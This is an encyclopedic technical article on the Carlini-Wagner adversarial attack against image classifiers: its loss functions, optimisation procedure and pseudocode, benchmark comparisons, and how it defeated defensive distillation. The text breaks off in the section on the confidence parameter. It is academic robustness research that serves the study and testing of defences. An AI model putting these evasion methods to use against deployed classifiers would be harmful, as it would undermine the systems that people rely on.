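# The Carlini-Wagner attack and over-optimised adversarial examples

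## Classifiers, logits and adversarial examples

The Carlini-Wagner attack finds a small change to an input that makes a neural network classifier give the wrong label. Carlini and Wagner (2016) developed it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* to test defensive distillation, a defence that had stopped the attacks of the time. Their attack succeeded on every image they tried. It has a setting that lets the user keep changing the input after the label has changed. How far the input goes past that point is important for detecting such inputs and for proving that a classifier's answer is stable.

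An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, under a stated distance measure, so that a classifier mislabels it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first described adversarial examples for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Their changes to photographs were nearly invisible, but AlexNet, an image classifier, labelled a whole column of the changed pictures "ostrich". Random noise is much less effective. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to 0%, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left accuracy at 51%, even though it made the digits hardly readable.

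### Logits and the softmax

An image classifier receives a list of numbers, one for each pixel of a greyscale image or three for each pixel of a colour one, usually between 0 and 1. A digit from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, gives 28 × 28 = 784 numbers. A photograph for Inception v3, which sorts pictures into 1,000 ImageNet classes, gives 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203. The network's layers turn that list into one score per class, called a logit, and the classifier's label is the class with the highest logit.

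A last step, the softmax, turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so people read them as the classifier's confidence in each class, although the wrong answers discussed below can also receive high probabilities. The softmax preserves the order of the logits, so it never changes the label. It does discard their overall level. Adding 100 to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

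The difference that matters most for an attack is the margin: the logit of the class the attacker wants minus the highest other logit. It is negative before the attack has worked, zero at a tie and positive afterwards. With only two classes, the probability of the wanted class depends on the margin $m$ alone:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

| Margin $m$ | Probability $p$ | Left for the other class | $p$ in 32-bit arithmetic | Slope of $p$ at $m$ |
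|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 |
| 17 | 0.99999996 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ | exactly 1 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 40 | 1 − 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | exactly 1 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

At a margin of 5 the probability is already close to 1, so increasing the margin further barely changes it. This flattening is called saturation, and rounding in a computer makes it complete. A 32-bit floating-point number, a common format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits, so adding anything smaller than 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸) to 1 returns exactly 1. The term $e^{-m}$ drops below that size at $m = 24 \ln 2 \approx 16.6$. From a margin of about 17 upwards, the computed probability is therefore exactly 1, and a margin of 17 can't be told from a margin of 40 by the probability alone. With more classes, this happens at a slightly larger margin. With $C$ classes the probability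 lies between $1/(1+(C-1)e^{-m})$ and $1/(1+e^{-m})$, so for ImageNet it is still at least 0.99996 at a margin of 17.

Most attacks follow gradients, and any gradient that passes through the softmax shrinks by the factor in the last column of the table. The curve is symmetrical, so the slope is just as flat at a margin of −40, where an attack on a very confident classifier would have to start. Carlini and Wagner found this problem in networks trained with defensive distillation, which divides the logits by a constant during training and removes the division afterwards. With a constant of 100, the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. In most cases the probabilities of the losing classes and the gradients rounded to 0, so attacks that worked through the probabilities stalled.

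Logits change much more steadily than probabilities. Carlini and Wagner took the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and followed the straight line from each image to its adversarial example. The target class's logit rose almost linearly along that line (correlation above 0.9). Its probability stayed flat for a long stretch, climbed suddenly and, if the attack continued, flattened again.

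### The decision boundary, and how far away it is

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest logit. Crossing it changes the label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, set out the geometry for the simplest case, a linear classifier with two classes and a score $f(x) = w^\top x + b$ whose sign decides the label. The boundary is then a flat surface, and the shortest way to it from an input $x_0$ runs at right angles:

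$$r = -\frac{f(x_0)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w, \qquad \|r\|_2 = \frac{|f(x_0)|}{\|w\|_2}$$

With more classes, the distance is the smallest such ratio across the rival classes, where each ratio is the gap in logits divided by the length of the difference between the two weight vectors. The nearest rival by distance may not have the second-highest logit.

Distance is thus the size of the margin divided by its slope, and margin and distance are easy to confuse. Distillation made the logits about eighty times larger, but the average L2 change that Carlini and Wagner needed on MNIST only rose from 1.76 to 2.2. A tiny change in the input can also change the margin a lot. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, trained a toy network to compute the logical AND of two inputs. Moving the second input from 0.37 to 0.43 raised the network's output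 from 0.11 to 0.95, which changed the margin by about 5.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes such steep slopes in image classifiers to the number of inputs. Take a linear score over $n$ inputs whose weights have average size $a$, and shift every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The score moves by $\epsilon a n$, which grows with $n$ even though no input changes by more than $\epsilon$. For the 268,203 numbers of an Inception image and an average weight of 0.01, a shift of one grey level in 255 moves the score by about 10.5. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers deliberately keep them close to linear to make training easier, and that this leaves them vulnerable to the same effect.

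### Targets, norms and access

A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong class, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. The margin for an untargeted attack is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class. Carlini and Wagner treated untargeted attacks as a shortcut for running a targeted attack against every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input. The taxonomy of Papernot and colleagues also includes the weaker goal of lowering the classifier's confidence without changing the label.

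The size of the change made to an input is called the distortion, and the field mostly measures it with three norms. The L0 norm is the number of pixels that differ. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives an L0 distortion of 784, an L2 distortion of 2.8 and an L-infinity distortion of 0.1. Flipping eight pixels from black to white gives an L0 distortion of 8, an L2 distortion of about 2.8 and an L-infinity distortion of 1. The two changes are practically equal in L2 distortion, though the first looks like a faint haze and the second like scattered white dots. Carlini and Wagner conceded that no such norm matches human perception perfectly and used all three, mainly because earlier attackers and defenders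 had.

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute its gradients. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a survey by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), defines a black-box attack as one in which the attacker can only observe the model's outputs. Carlini and Wagner argued that white-box access is a realistic assumption, because an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute, attack it with full access, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the original.

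### The two goals of an attack

Every attacker juggles two quantities, the size of the change and how badly the classifier goes wrong. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, write this as a single problem with two objectives,

$$\min_{\delta}\ \big(L(x+\delta, y),\ \|\delta\|_p\big)$$

where $\delta$ is the change, $y$ the correct label and $L$ a loss that falls as the classifier errs more strongly. The two pull against each other, since a more confident error generally takes a larger change. Attack designers have settled this in two ways.

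A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that flips the label. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) states this as minimising $\|\delta\|_p$ subject to the highest logit belonging to some class other than $y$, with $x+\delta$ still a valid image. A margin barely above zero satisfies the logit condition as well as a margin of 40 does, so the attack has no reason to seek higher confidence and the solution lies at the decision boundary. Practical algorithms only approximate this solution, so the distance they return is an upper bound on the true minimum.

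A fixed-budget attack looks for the most confident misclassification it can find within a limit $\epsilon$ on the distortion. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) calls such attacks "maximum-confidence". The name fits because the objective keeps improving past the decision boundary, so an attack with a large budget will end up well beyond it.

A fixed-budget attack measures the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right at one budget. The distances from a minimum-norm attack give that share for every budget. This matters when comparing defences, because their ranking can depend heavily on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget for L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by five places or more.

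### Early attacks, and where they stopped

The L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues, named after its optimiser, minimises a weighted sum of the distortion and the classifier's loss for a chosen label, and adjusts the weight to find the closest image that gets that label. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in one step, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) of Papernot and colleagues changes pixels two at a time, choosing those that most raise the target class's score relative to the others, until the image gets the target label or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit. DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treats the classifier as linear around the current input, steps to the nearest boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats until the label changes.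 It also enlarges the total change by 2% to make sure the image crosses the classifier's boundary.

DeepFool and JSMA thus stop almost as soon as the input is misclassified. The fast gradient sign method always uses the full perturbation allowed, whatever the margin, so it can produce confident errors. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, one of the networks that Goodfellow and colleagues tested mislabelled 89.4% of the changed digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. For ten classes, a probability of 97.6% corresponds to a margin between 3.7 and 5.9. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported that DeepFool's changes were about five times smaller on average than those of the fast gradient sign method, but they measured this in the L2 norm, which the fast gradient sign method is not designed to minimise.

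An attacker who only wants a wrong label has no reason to continue once the label has flipped. But if the defender rejects every input whose top probability falls below a threshold, the attacker has to go past the boundary, where two tied classes can have at most 0.5 each. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), which describes an addition to a software library of attacks, assumes that an attacker facing such a threshold prefers the more confident of two adversarial examples. However, a defender can also check the logits directly, and an input at margin 40 may have logits that ordinary images never produce, even though its probability is identical to that of an input at margin 17.

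A robustness certificate is a proof, or a statistical guarantee, that the label stays constant within a stated radius of an input. For an adversarial example just past the decision boundary, that radius must be tiny because the correct label is a short step away. Deep inside the wrong class's region the radius can be large, so a wrong label can receive a strong certificate. The best place for the attacker to stop therefore depends on the defence, and Carlini and Wagner's objective lets the attacker choose it by setting a parameter.

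## How the Carlini-Wagner attack works

Carlini and Wagner built three targeted minimum-norm attacks, one each for the L2, L0 and L-infinity norms. The L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly on fewer and fewer pixels, and the L-infinity attack replaces the L2 attack's distance term.

### From a constraint to a penalty

For an image $x$ and a target class $t$, the L2 problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) = t \ \text{ and } \ x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

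where $C$ gives the classifier's label. Gradient methods can't work with the condition on the label. As the image changes, the label stays the same for a while and then jumps to another class, so it has no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore looked for a function $f$ that changes gradually and is zero or negative exactly when the label is $t$. They dropped the condition and added $f$ to the objective with a weight $c$, the trade-off constant:

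$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The older L-BFGS attack also minimises a weighted sum of distortion and loss. The main difference is the choice of $f$. With $Z(x')_i$ for the logit of class $i$, the Carlini-Wagner loss is

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ 0\Big)$$

The function $f$ is the margin with its sign reversed and negative values set to zero. While another class has the highest logit, $f$ equals the difference between that logit and the target's. Once the target's logit is the highest, $f$ is constant and only the distance term has a gradient, which pulls the image back towards the original. The two terms balance at the decision boundary. Replacing the zero with $-\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the confidence parameter, moves the balance point deeper into the target class.

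A linear case shows what $c$ does. Suppose the margin starts at $-m_0$ and changes by $w^\top\delta$. The minimum of the objective is then

$$\delta = \min\left(\frac{c}{2},\ \frac{m_0}{\|w\|_2^2}\right) w$$

If $c$ is below $2m_0/\|w\|_2^2$, the attack fails because the image does not reach the boundary. For every larger $c$, the attack finds the same shortest step to the boundary.

The choice of $c$ matters more on real networks. Carlini and Wagner ran the attack on MNIST with values of $c$ from 0.01 to 100. It rarely succeeded when $c$ was below 0.1 and always succeeded above 1, but the changes became larger. When $c$ is large, the first steps of gradient descent go wherever $f$ falls fastest and ignore the distance, so the attack may settle in a poor local minimum. The best simple rule was to use the smallest $c$ for which the attack succeeds. In 70% of cases, this gave a distortion within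 5% of the best that any $c$ gave, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

### Keeping the pixels valid

Carlini and Wagner compared three ways to keep every pixel within the required range of 0 to 1. Projected gradient descent takes an ordinary step and then clips any pixel outside the range. This interferes with optimisers that build each step from a running average of past gradients, because clipping changes the image without correcting the average. Clipped gradient descent puts the clipping inside $f$ instead. A pixel can then drift far above 1, where small changes to it don't affect its clipped value, so the gradient can't guide it back into range.

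The third way is a change of variables. The attack optimises a new variable $w$, one number per pixel value, and computes the image from it:

$$x + \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w) + 1\big)$$

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any $w$ gives a valid image, and the attacker can use any standard optimiser.

Pixels do not all respond equally to changes in $w$. A pixel with value $p$ changes at a rate of $2p(1-p)$ with respect to its $w$. This slope is 0.5 for mid-grey and zero for pure black or white. Pure black would need $w = -\infty$, so the published code, *l2_attack.py* by Carlini (2016), first scales the image by a factor just below 1. A black pixel then starts at $w \approx -7.6$ with a slope of about 5 × 10⁻⁷. Most of an MNIST digit is black, so most of its pixels start with this slope. The optimiser, Adam, makes up for much of the unevenness by dividing each variable's step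 by the recent size of that variable's gradient.

In tests on MNIST with the logit-based loss and random targets, projected descent gave slightly less distortion on average (3.41) than the tanh change of variables (3.47), while clipped descent gave more (4.11). Carlini and Wagner still built the L2 attack on the change of variables. They also tried plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum, which found solutions as good as Adam's but much more slowly.

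### The full procedure

The pseudocode below uses the numbers of rounds and steps from the paper and the schedule for $c$ from Carlini's code. It leaves the confidence parameter at zero.

```
Input: image x with values in [0, 1], target class t

 1  c = 0.001;  lower = 0;  upper = unknown;  best = none
 2  repeat 20 times:
 3      w = arctanh(2x - 1), with x scaled slightly to avoid infinity
 4      reset Adam;  success = false
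 5      repeat up to 10,000 times:
 6          x' = (tanh(w) + 1) / 2
 7          f  = max( highest logit of x' among classes other than t
                      - logit of t,  0 )
 8          if the classifier labels x' as t:
 9              success = true
10              if x' is closer to x than best is:  best = x'
11          take one Adam step on w to lower  ||x' - x||^2 + c * f
12      if success:  upper = c
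13      else:        lower = c
14      if upper is unknown:  c = 10 * c
15      else:                 c = (lower + upper) / 2
16  round every value of best to the nearest multiple of 1/255
17  if the label is no longer t:
18      change one value at a time, greedily, until the label is t again
19  return best
```

Suppose the attack needs a $c$ of about 0.5. It fails at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, then succeeds at 1. Each later round halves the interval between 0.1 and 1, so five more rounds narrow it to a width of about 0.03.

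Line 10 affects where the result lies, because the attack returns the successful image closest to the original from any step of any round, which need not be the last one. Once an image crosses the boundary, the distance term pulls it back, so the optimiser repeatedly returns to the boundary and the attack records the closest image for which the target class had the highest score.

Gradient descent can also get stuck in a local minimum. To reduce that risk, Carlini and Wagner started it from several random points near the original image, each no farther from it than the closest adversarial example found so far.

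The attack runs up to 20 rounds of 10,000 steps, or 200,000 steps, for one image and one target. Many of these steps are a precaution, since Adam came within 5% of its optimum in 1,000 steps 92% of the time. Software libraries use fewer steps under the same name. Carlini's code defaults to nine rounds, or 90,000 steps. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner* defaults to five rounds of 1,000 steps. Kim's (2020) usage example for *Torchattacks*, another library, uses 100 steps with $c$ fixed at 1.

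Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) note in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* that fixing $c$ speeds up the attack. But if the fixed $c$ is too small for a given image, the attack never gets that image across the boundary, no matter how many steps it takes. A defence that survives 100 steps at one $c$ has passed a much weaker test than the one in the Carlini-Wagner paper. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) called the full attack impractical for training robust models because it needs many iterations, and later attacks need far fewer.

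### Rounding to whole pixel values

The optimiser works with continuous numbers, but an image file stores each value as one of 256 levels, so saving the image rounds the values. Rounding rarely alters the outcome when the changes are large, as with the fast gradient sign method at $\epsilon = 0.1$, which moves every value by about 25 levels.

The Carlini-Wagner attack can change pixel values by much less than one level. Its average untargeted L2 distortion on ImageNet was 0.32. Spread evenly over the 268,203 numbers of an Inception image, that is about a sixth of a level each, and rounding would erase all of it. A change with this distortion can remain after rounding only if it is concentrated in at most about 6,700 values, each differing by one level. Lines 17 and 18 of the pseudocode deal with this rounding problem. Carlini and Wagner reported that the greedy repair never failed, and their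 success rates count only images with whole pixel values.

### Seven candidate losses

Many functions are zero or negative exactly when the model outputs the attacker's target class. Carlini and Wagner tested seven of them on 1,000 MNIST instances. The table gives their results with the tanh variables, for a randomly chosen target class and for the hardest target class of each image. $F_i$ is the softmax probability of class $i$, $s$ is the correct class, $(a)^+$ means $\max(a, 0)$, and softplus$(a) = \log(1+e^a)$ is a smooth version of $(a)^+$.

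| Loss | Formula | Random target: distortion (success) | Hardest target: distortion (success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | $1 + \log F_s$ | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| f2 | $(\max_{i\neq t} F_i - F_t)^+$ | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| f3 | softplus$(\max_{i\neq t} F_i - F_t) - \log 2$ | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| f4 | $(0.5 - F_t)^+$ | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| f5 | $-\log(2F_t)$ | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
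| f6 | $(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i - Z_t)^+$ | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| f7 | softplus$(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i - Z_t) - \log 2$ | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

The distortions are averages over successful attacks only, so the low figures for f2 and f3 come from the easier images and don't show that these losses find smaller changes. Carlini and Wagner elsewhere report distortions about half as large as all of these for the finished L2 attack on MNIST. They don't explain the difference, but it would roughly fit if this experiment measured squared distances.

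Two formulas in the table differ from the paper's, which can't be right as printed. The paper prints f5 as the logarithm of $2F_t - 2$, which is undefined because $2F_t - 2$ is never positive. It prints f1 with the target class, but minimising that formula would make the target less likely. The paper defines $s$ as the correct class but doesn't use it in any of the printed formulas, and f1 makes more sense with $s$ in place of the target. Even then, minimising f1 only drives the image away from its correct class, and it is unclear how that reached a chosen target every time.

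**Why the probability losses fail.** The problem is easiest to see in f4, whose gradient is that of the target's probability. A step of length $\varepsilon$ away from the original costs $\varepsilon$ in distance (taking the norm without the square) and lowers the penalty by $c\,\varepsilon\,\|\nabla f\|$. The step only pays if

$$c > \frac{1}{\|\nabla f\|}$$

Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. Leaving the original therefore takes a $c$ of about 2²⁰, roughly a million, although a $c$ of 2 would be enough near the boundary. When they allowed constants between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10¹⁰, the average constant for f4 was 10⁶, in line with this estimate.

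With $c$ at a million, the penalty's gradient near the boundary is about 500,000. The gradient of the squared distance is twice the distance, or about 3.5 for a typical MNIST change. The distance term therefore has almost no influence on the direction, and the image crosses the boundary wherever the target's probability rises fastest. For some images the starting gradient probably rounds to zero, and then no value of $c$ helps. The published code's default settings couldn't reach the necessary value, because nine rounds that start at 0.001 and multiply by ten end at 100,000.

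Using logits avoids the problem because the target's logit rises almost linearly between an image and its adversarial example, as measured in the previous section. The gradient of a logit difference therefore stays about the same size along the whole path, so a $c$ that is just large enough at the start is still about right at the boundary. This is close to the linear case above, in which a single constant suffices.

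Carlini and Wagner concluded that cross-entropy (f1), the loss that earlier work had mostly recommended, was the worst of the seven, but their table supports a narrower claim. Among the losses that always succeeded, f1 gave the largest changes, while f2, f3 and f4 failed on about half of the random targets. The loss f5, which came within about 3% of f6, is also a cross-entropy, calculated for the target class and shifted by a constant.

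A loss can use probabilities and still work well, as long as its gradient doesn't vanish at the original image. Taking the logarithm of the probability prevents this because it undoes the softmax. With two classes, $-\log F_t = \log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin, so f5 and f7 are the same function. At a margin of −14, its slope is almost exactly −1, like that of the logit difference, while the slope of the probability is below one in a million.

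The losses also differ past the boundary. The cut-off in f2, f4 and f6 removes any reward for further progress, while f3, f5 and f7 still give a small reward, which for f5 and f7 totals at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Only f1 has no floor, so it keeps rewarding a lower probability for the correct class. f6 is the best choice for an attacker who wants to control where the image stops, because its stopping point is a number on the logit scale.

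### The L0 attack

The L0 norm counts changed pixels, so it has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner work around this by eliminating pixels. Their L0 attack first runs the L2 attack with every pixel free to change. It then finds the pixel that contributed least to the result, permanently fixes it at its original value, and runs the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels. It repeats this until the L2 attack fails, then returns the last successful image.

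The attack measures a pixel's contribution by multiplying how much the pixel changed by the gradient of $f$ at that pixel. A pixel may have changed a lot even though the classifier is barely sensitive to it, and fixing it at its original value then has little effect. The simpler rule of fixing whichever pixel changed least gave L0 distortions 1.5 times higher. The final set is minimal in that the procedure can't shrink it further, though a smaller set may exist.

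JSMA, the earlier L0 attack, adds pixels to the set it changes instead of removing them. It adds two at a time, so it has to compare every pair. For a full-size ImageNet image, that means comparing about 2³⁶ pairs at each step, and Carlini and Wagner could not run JSMA on images that large.

Running the L2 attack hundreds of times would be slow, so each run starts from the previous solution. In *l0_attack.py* by Carlini (2016), each run also stops at its first success, and the program doubles $c$ after a failure, whereas the L2 code multiplies it by ten. The program can fix several pixels at once, up to about nine on an MNIST digit when all 784 pixels have changed and at most two when 16 changed pixels remain. It stops with an error if the model's outputs look like probabilities, because the method needs logits.

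### The L-infinity attack

The gradient of the L-infinity norm is misleading because it depends only on the pixel that changed most. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by slightly less. Gradient descent reduces the first change but does nothing to limit the second, which may grow until it is the larger of the two. The next step then reduces the second, and the first may grow again. Carlini and Wagner found that the search oscillates like this and makes almost no progress.

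They replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \big(|\delta_i| - \tau\big)^+$$

(The paper prints $\delta_i$ without the absolute value, which would leave darkened pixels unpenalised.) All large changes now shrink together, and changes below the threshold $\tau$ are not penalised. The threshold starts at 1. If every change is below $\tau$, the attack lowers $\tau$ by 10% and continues from the current solution. Otherwise it stops. Reaching 0.16, the average result on MNIST, takes about 18 reductions, and reaching 0.013, a typical result on CIFAR-10, takes about 42.

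This penalty is zero for any change no larger than $\tau$. Once all the changes are within $\tau$, the penalty in the L-infinity attack no longer moves the image back towards the original, and only lowering $\tau$ forces the changes to shrink further.

### How the attacks compared

Carlini and Wagner tested on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on 1,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3 labelled correctly. Each cell of the table gives the average distortion, first for the easiest wrong class (for ImageNet, an untargeted attack) and then for a random target class. The success rate is 100% unless the table gives another figure.

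| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L2** | | | |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.36 / 1.76 | 0.17 / 0.33 | 0.32 / 0.96 |
| DeepFool | 2.11 / untargeted only | 0.85 / untargeted only | 0.91 / untargeted only |
| **L-infinity** | | | |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.13 / 0.16 | 0.0092 / 0.013 | 0.004 / 0.006 |
| Iterative gradient sign | 0.14 / 0.19 | 0.0078 / 0.014 | 0.004 / 0.01 (99%) |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.22 / 0.26 (42%) | 0.015 (99%) / 0.029 (51%) | 0.004 / 0.064 (2%) |
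| **L0** | | | |
| Carlini-Wagner | 8.5 / 16 | 5.9 / 13 | 48 / 410 |
| JSMA on logits | 20 / 56 | 20 / 58 | fails |
| JSMA on probabilities | 17 / 45 | 25 / 110 | fails |

The Carlini-Wagner attack's advantage is clearest in the L2 and L0 norms. In L2, DeepFool's changes were about 1.6 times larger on MNIST, nearly three times larger on ImageNet and five times larger on CIFAR-10, because DeepFool stops at the first success and doesn't search for a closer point on the boundary. In L0, JSMA changed between two and eight times as many pixels. The gap was wider still for the hardest targets on CIFAR-10, where the version of JSMA that uses probabilities changed 240 pixels and the Carlini-Wagner attack changed 24.

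Results are much closer in the L-infinity norm, where Carlini and Wagner compared their attack with the iterative gradient sign method, which repeats the fast gradient sign step in small increments. They searched for the smallest budget at which that method worked. With random targets on CIFAR-10, the size of its changes came within 8% of their own attack's. For the easiest target class its changes were smaller, 0.0078 against 0.0092, which contradicts their claim that their attacks find closer examples in every case.

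The single-step version fell far behind when it had to hit a chosen class, reaching a random target on ImageNet only 2% of the time. It was a weak benchmark, though. Carlini points out in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* that it was designed to demonstrate the linearity of neural networks and is a poor test of robustness.

On ImageNet, the untargeted attack needed an average L-infinity distortion of 0.004, or about one grey level in 255. Targeting a random class took 0.006 (about 1.5 levels), and targeting the least likely class took 0.01 (about 2.5 levels). Nobody would see changes this small, but the targeted averages don't quite support Carlini and Wagner's claim that they could give an image any label by flipping the lowest bit of each pixel value.

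Carlini and Wagner also ran their attacks from a completely black image. JSMA had produced patterns that a person could recognise as some of the target digits, including 0, 2, 3 and 5. The stronger attacks produced no recognisable digits, so an image could receive the target label without the shapes JSMA had produced.

The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 attacks, and the L-infinity attack was about 10 times slower than the iterative gradient sign method. Still, no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

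### Breaking defensive distillation

The attack became known for defeating defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. The defender trains a first network with a softmax that divides the logits by a constant $T$, called the temperature. The defender then trains a second network with the same architecture on the first network's probabilities for every training image, again at temperature $T$. After training, the second network runs at temperature 1.

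The probabilities carry more information than plain labels. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", from which the second network can learn that the two digits look alike. Papernot and colleagues expected training on these probabilities to give a smoother classifier that reacts less to small changes.

They ran JSMA on 100 test images with all nine wrong classes as targets and let it change at most 112 pixels. On MNIST, it succeeded in 95.89% of attempts against an ordinary network, but against distilled networks the rate was 24.67% at a temperature of 5, 1.34% at 20 and 0.45% at 100. On CIFAR-10, distillation reduced the rate from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

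Papernot and colleagues attributed the effect to small gradients. Without distillation, 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰. With distillation at a temperature of 100, 7,908 did. They took these gradients as evidence of a smooth classifier. But they used 32-bit arithmetic, where the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so many of the gradients were at or near that limit. A saturated softmax also produces such gradients, even when the decision boundary is close.

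That second explanation turned out to be correct. During training the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger to produce the same probabilities, and they stay that large when the network is used. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) first reported the resulting rise in the logits' average L1 norm (the sum of their absolute values), from 5.8 to 482. At that scale, a margin of 5 becomes about 415, and the losing class has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which a 32-bit number can only store as zero.

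Earlier attacks then failed for different reasons:

- L-BFGS and DeepFool needed the gradient of the softmax output, which was almost always zero. The version of JSMA that Papernot and colleagues had used against their own defence had the same problem.
- JSMA on logits had usable gradients but a poor rule for choosing pixels. It counts every logit equally. If a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and that of a hopeless class by 15, the attack rejects the pixel, even though the hopeless class stays hopeless. Larger logits make such mistakes more common.
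- The fast gradient sign method also met zero gradients at first. But dividing the logits by $T$ again, which restores the gradients, did not rescue it, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

In their short paper of July 2016, Carlini and Wagner repaired JSMA for use against distilled networks with a few small changes. They divided the logits by $T$ before the softmax, took gradients of the resulting probabilities and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average, though they warned that this comparison was not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

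The three new attacks needed no such repair. They succeeded on every image, with these average distortions for random targets:

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the L2 distortion rose by about 80%. But the distortion was still tiny, since an L2 distortion of 0.60 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by less than three grey levels.

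The linear case shows why larger logits don't stop the attack. Multiplying all logits by 100 multiplies both the starting gap $m_0$ and the slope $w$ by 100, so the distance to the boundary stays the same. The smallest working constant, $2m_0/\|w\|_2^2$, falls by a factor of 100, and the search for $c$ finds this smaller value.

Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate dropped quickly as the temperature rose, as in the original work. But for their L2 attack, the correlation between temperature and average distortion was −0.05, effectively zero. Raising the temperature therefore made JSMA fail more often without moving the decision boundary further away.

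The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that defensive distillation can count as gradient masking, a term for defences that deprive an attacker of useful gradients but leave the adversarial examples in place. It also mentions a later version of distillation meant to fix the numerical instabilities. Breaking the original may not have required a new attack, since *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that much simpler methods also get past it, including TGSM, a targeted form of the gradient sign method.

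Distillation was the first of many defences broken this way. In his dissertation, *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses* (2018), Carlini counts 14 that he broke with his attacks. Carlini and Wagner also defeated distillation without using gradients from the defended network. They raised $\kappa$ to make high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary network, then ran the distilled network on those examples.

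## What the confidence parameter does

When Carlini and Wagner compared their attack with earlier ones, they kept the confidence parameter $\kappa$ at zero, so the attack settled at the decision boundary. With $m(x')$ for the margin, the loss for any $\kappa$ is

$$f(x') = \max\big(-m(x'),\ -\kappa\big)$$

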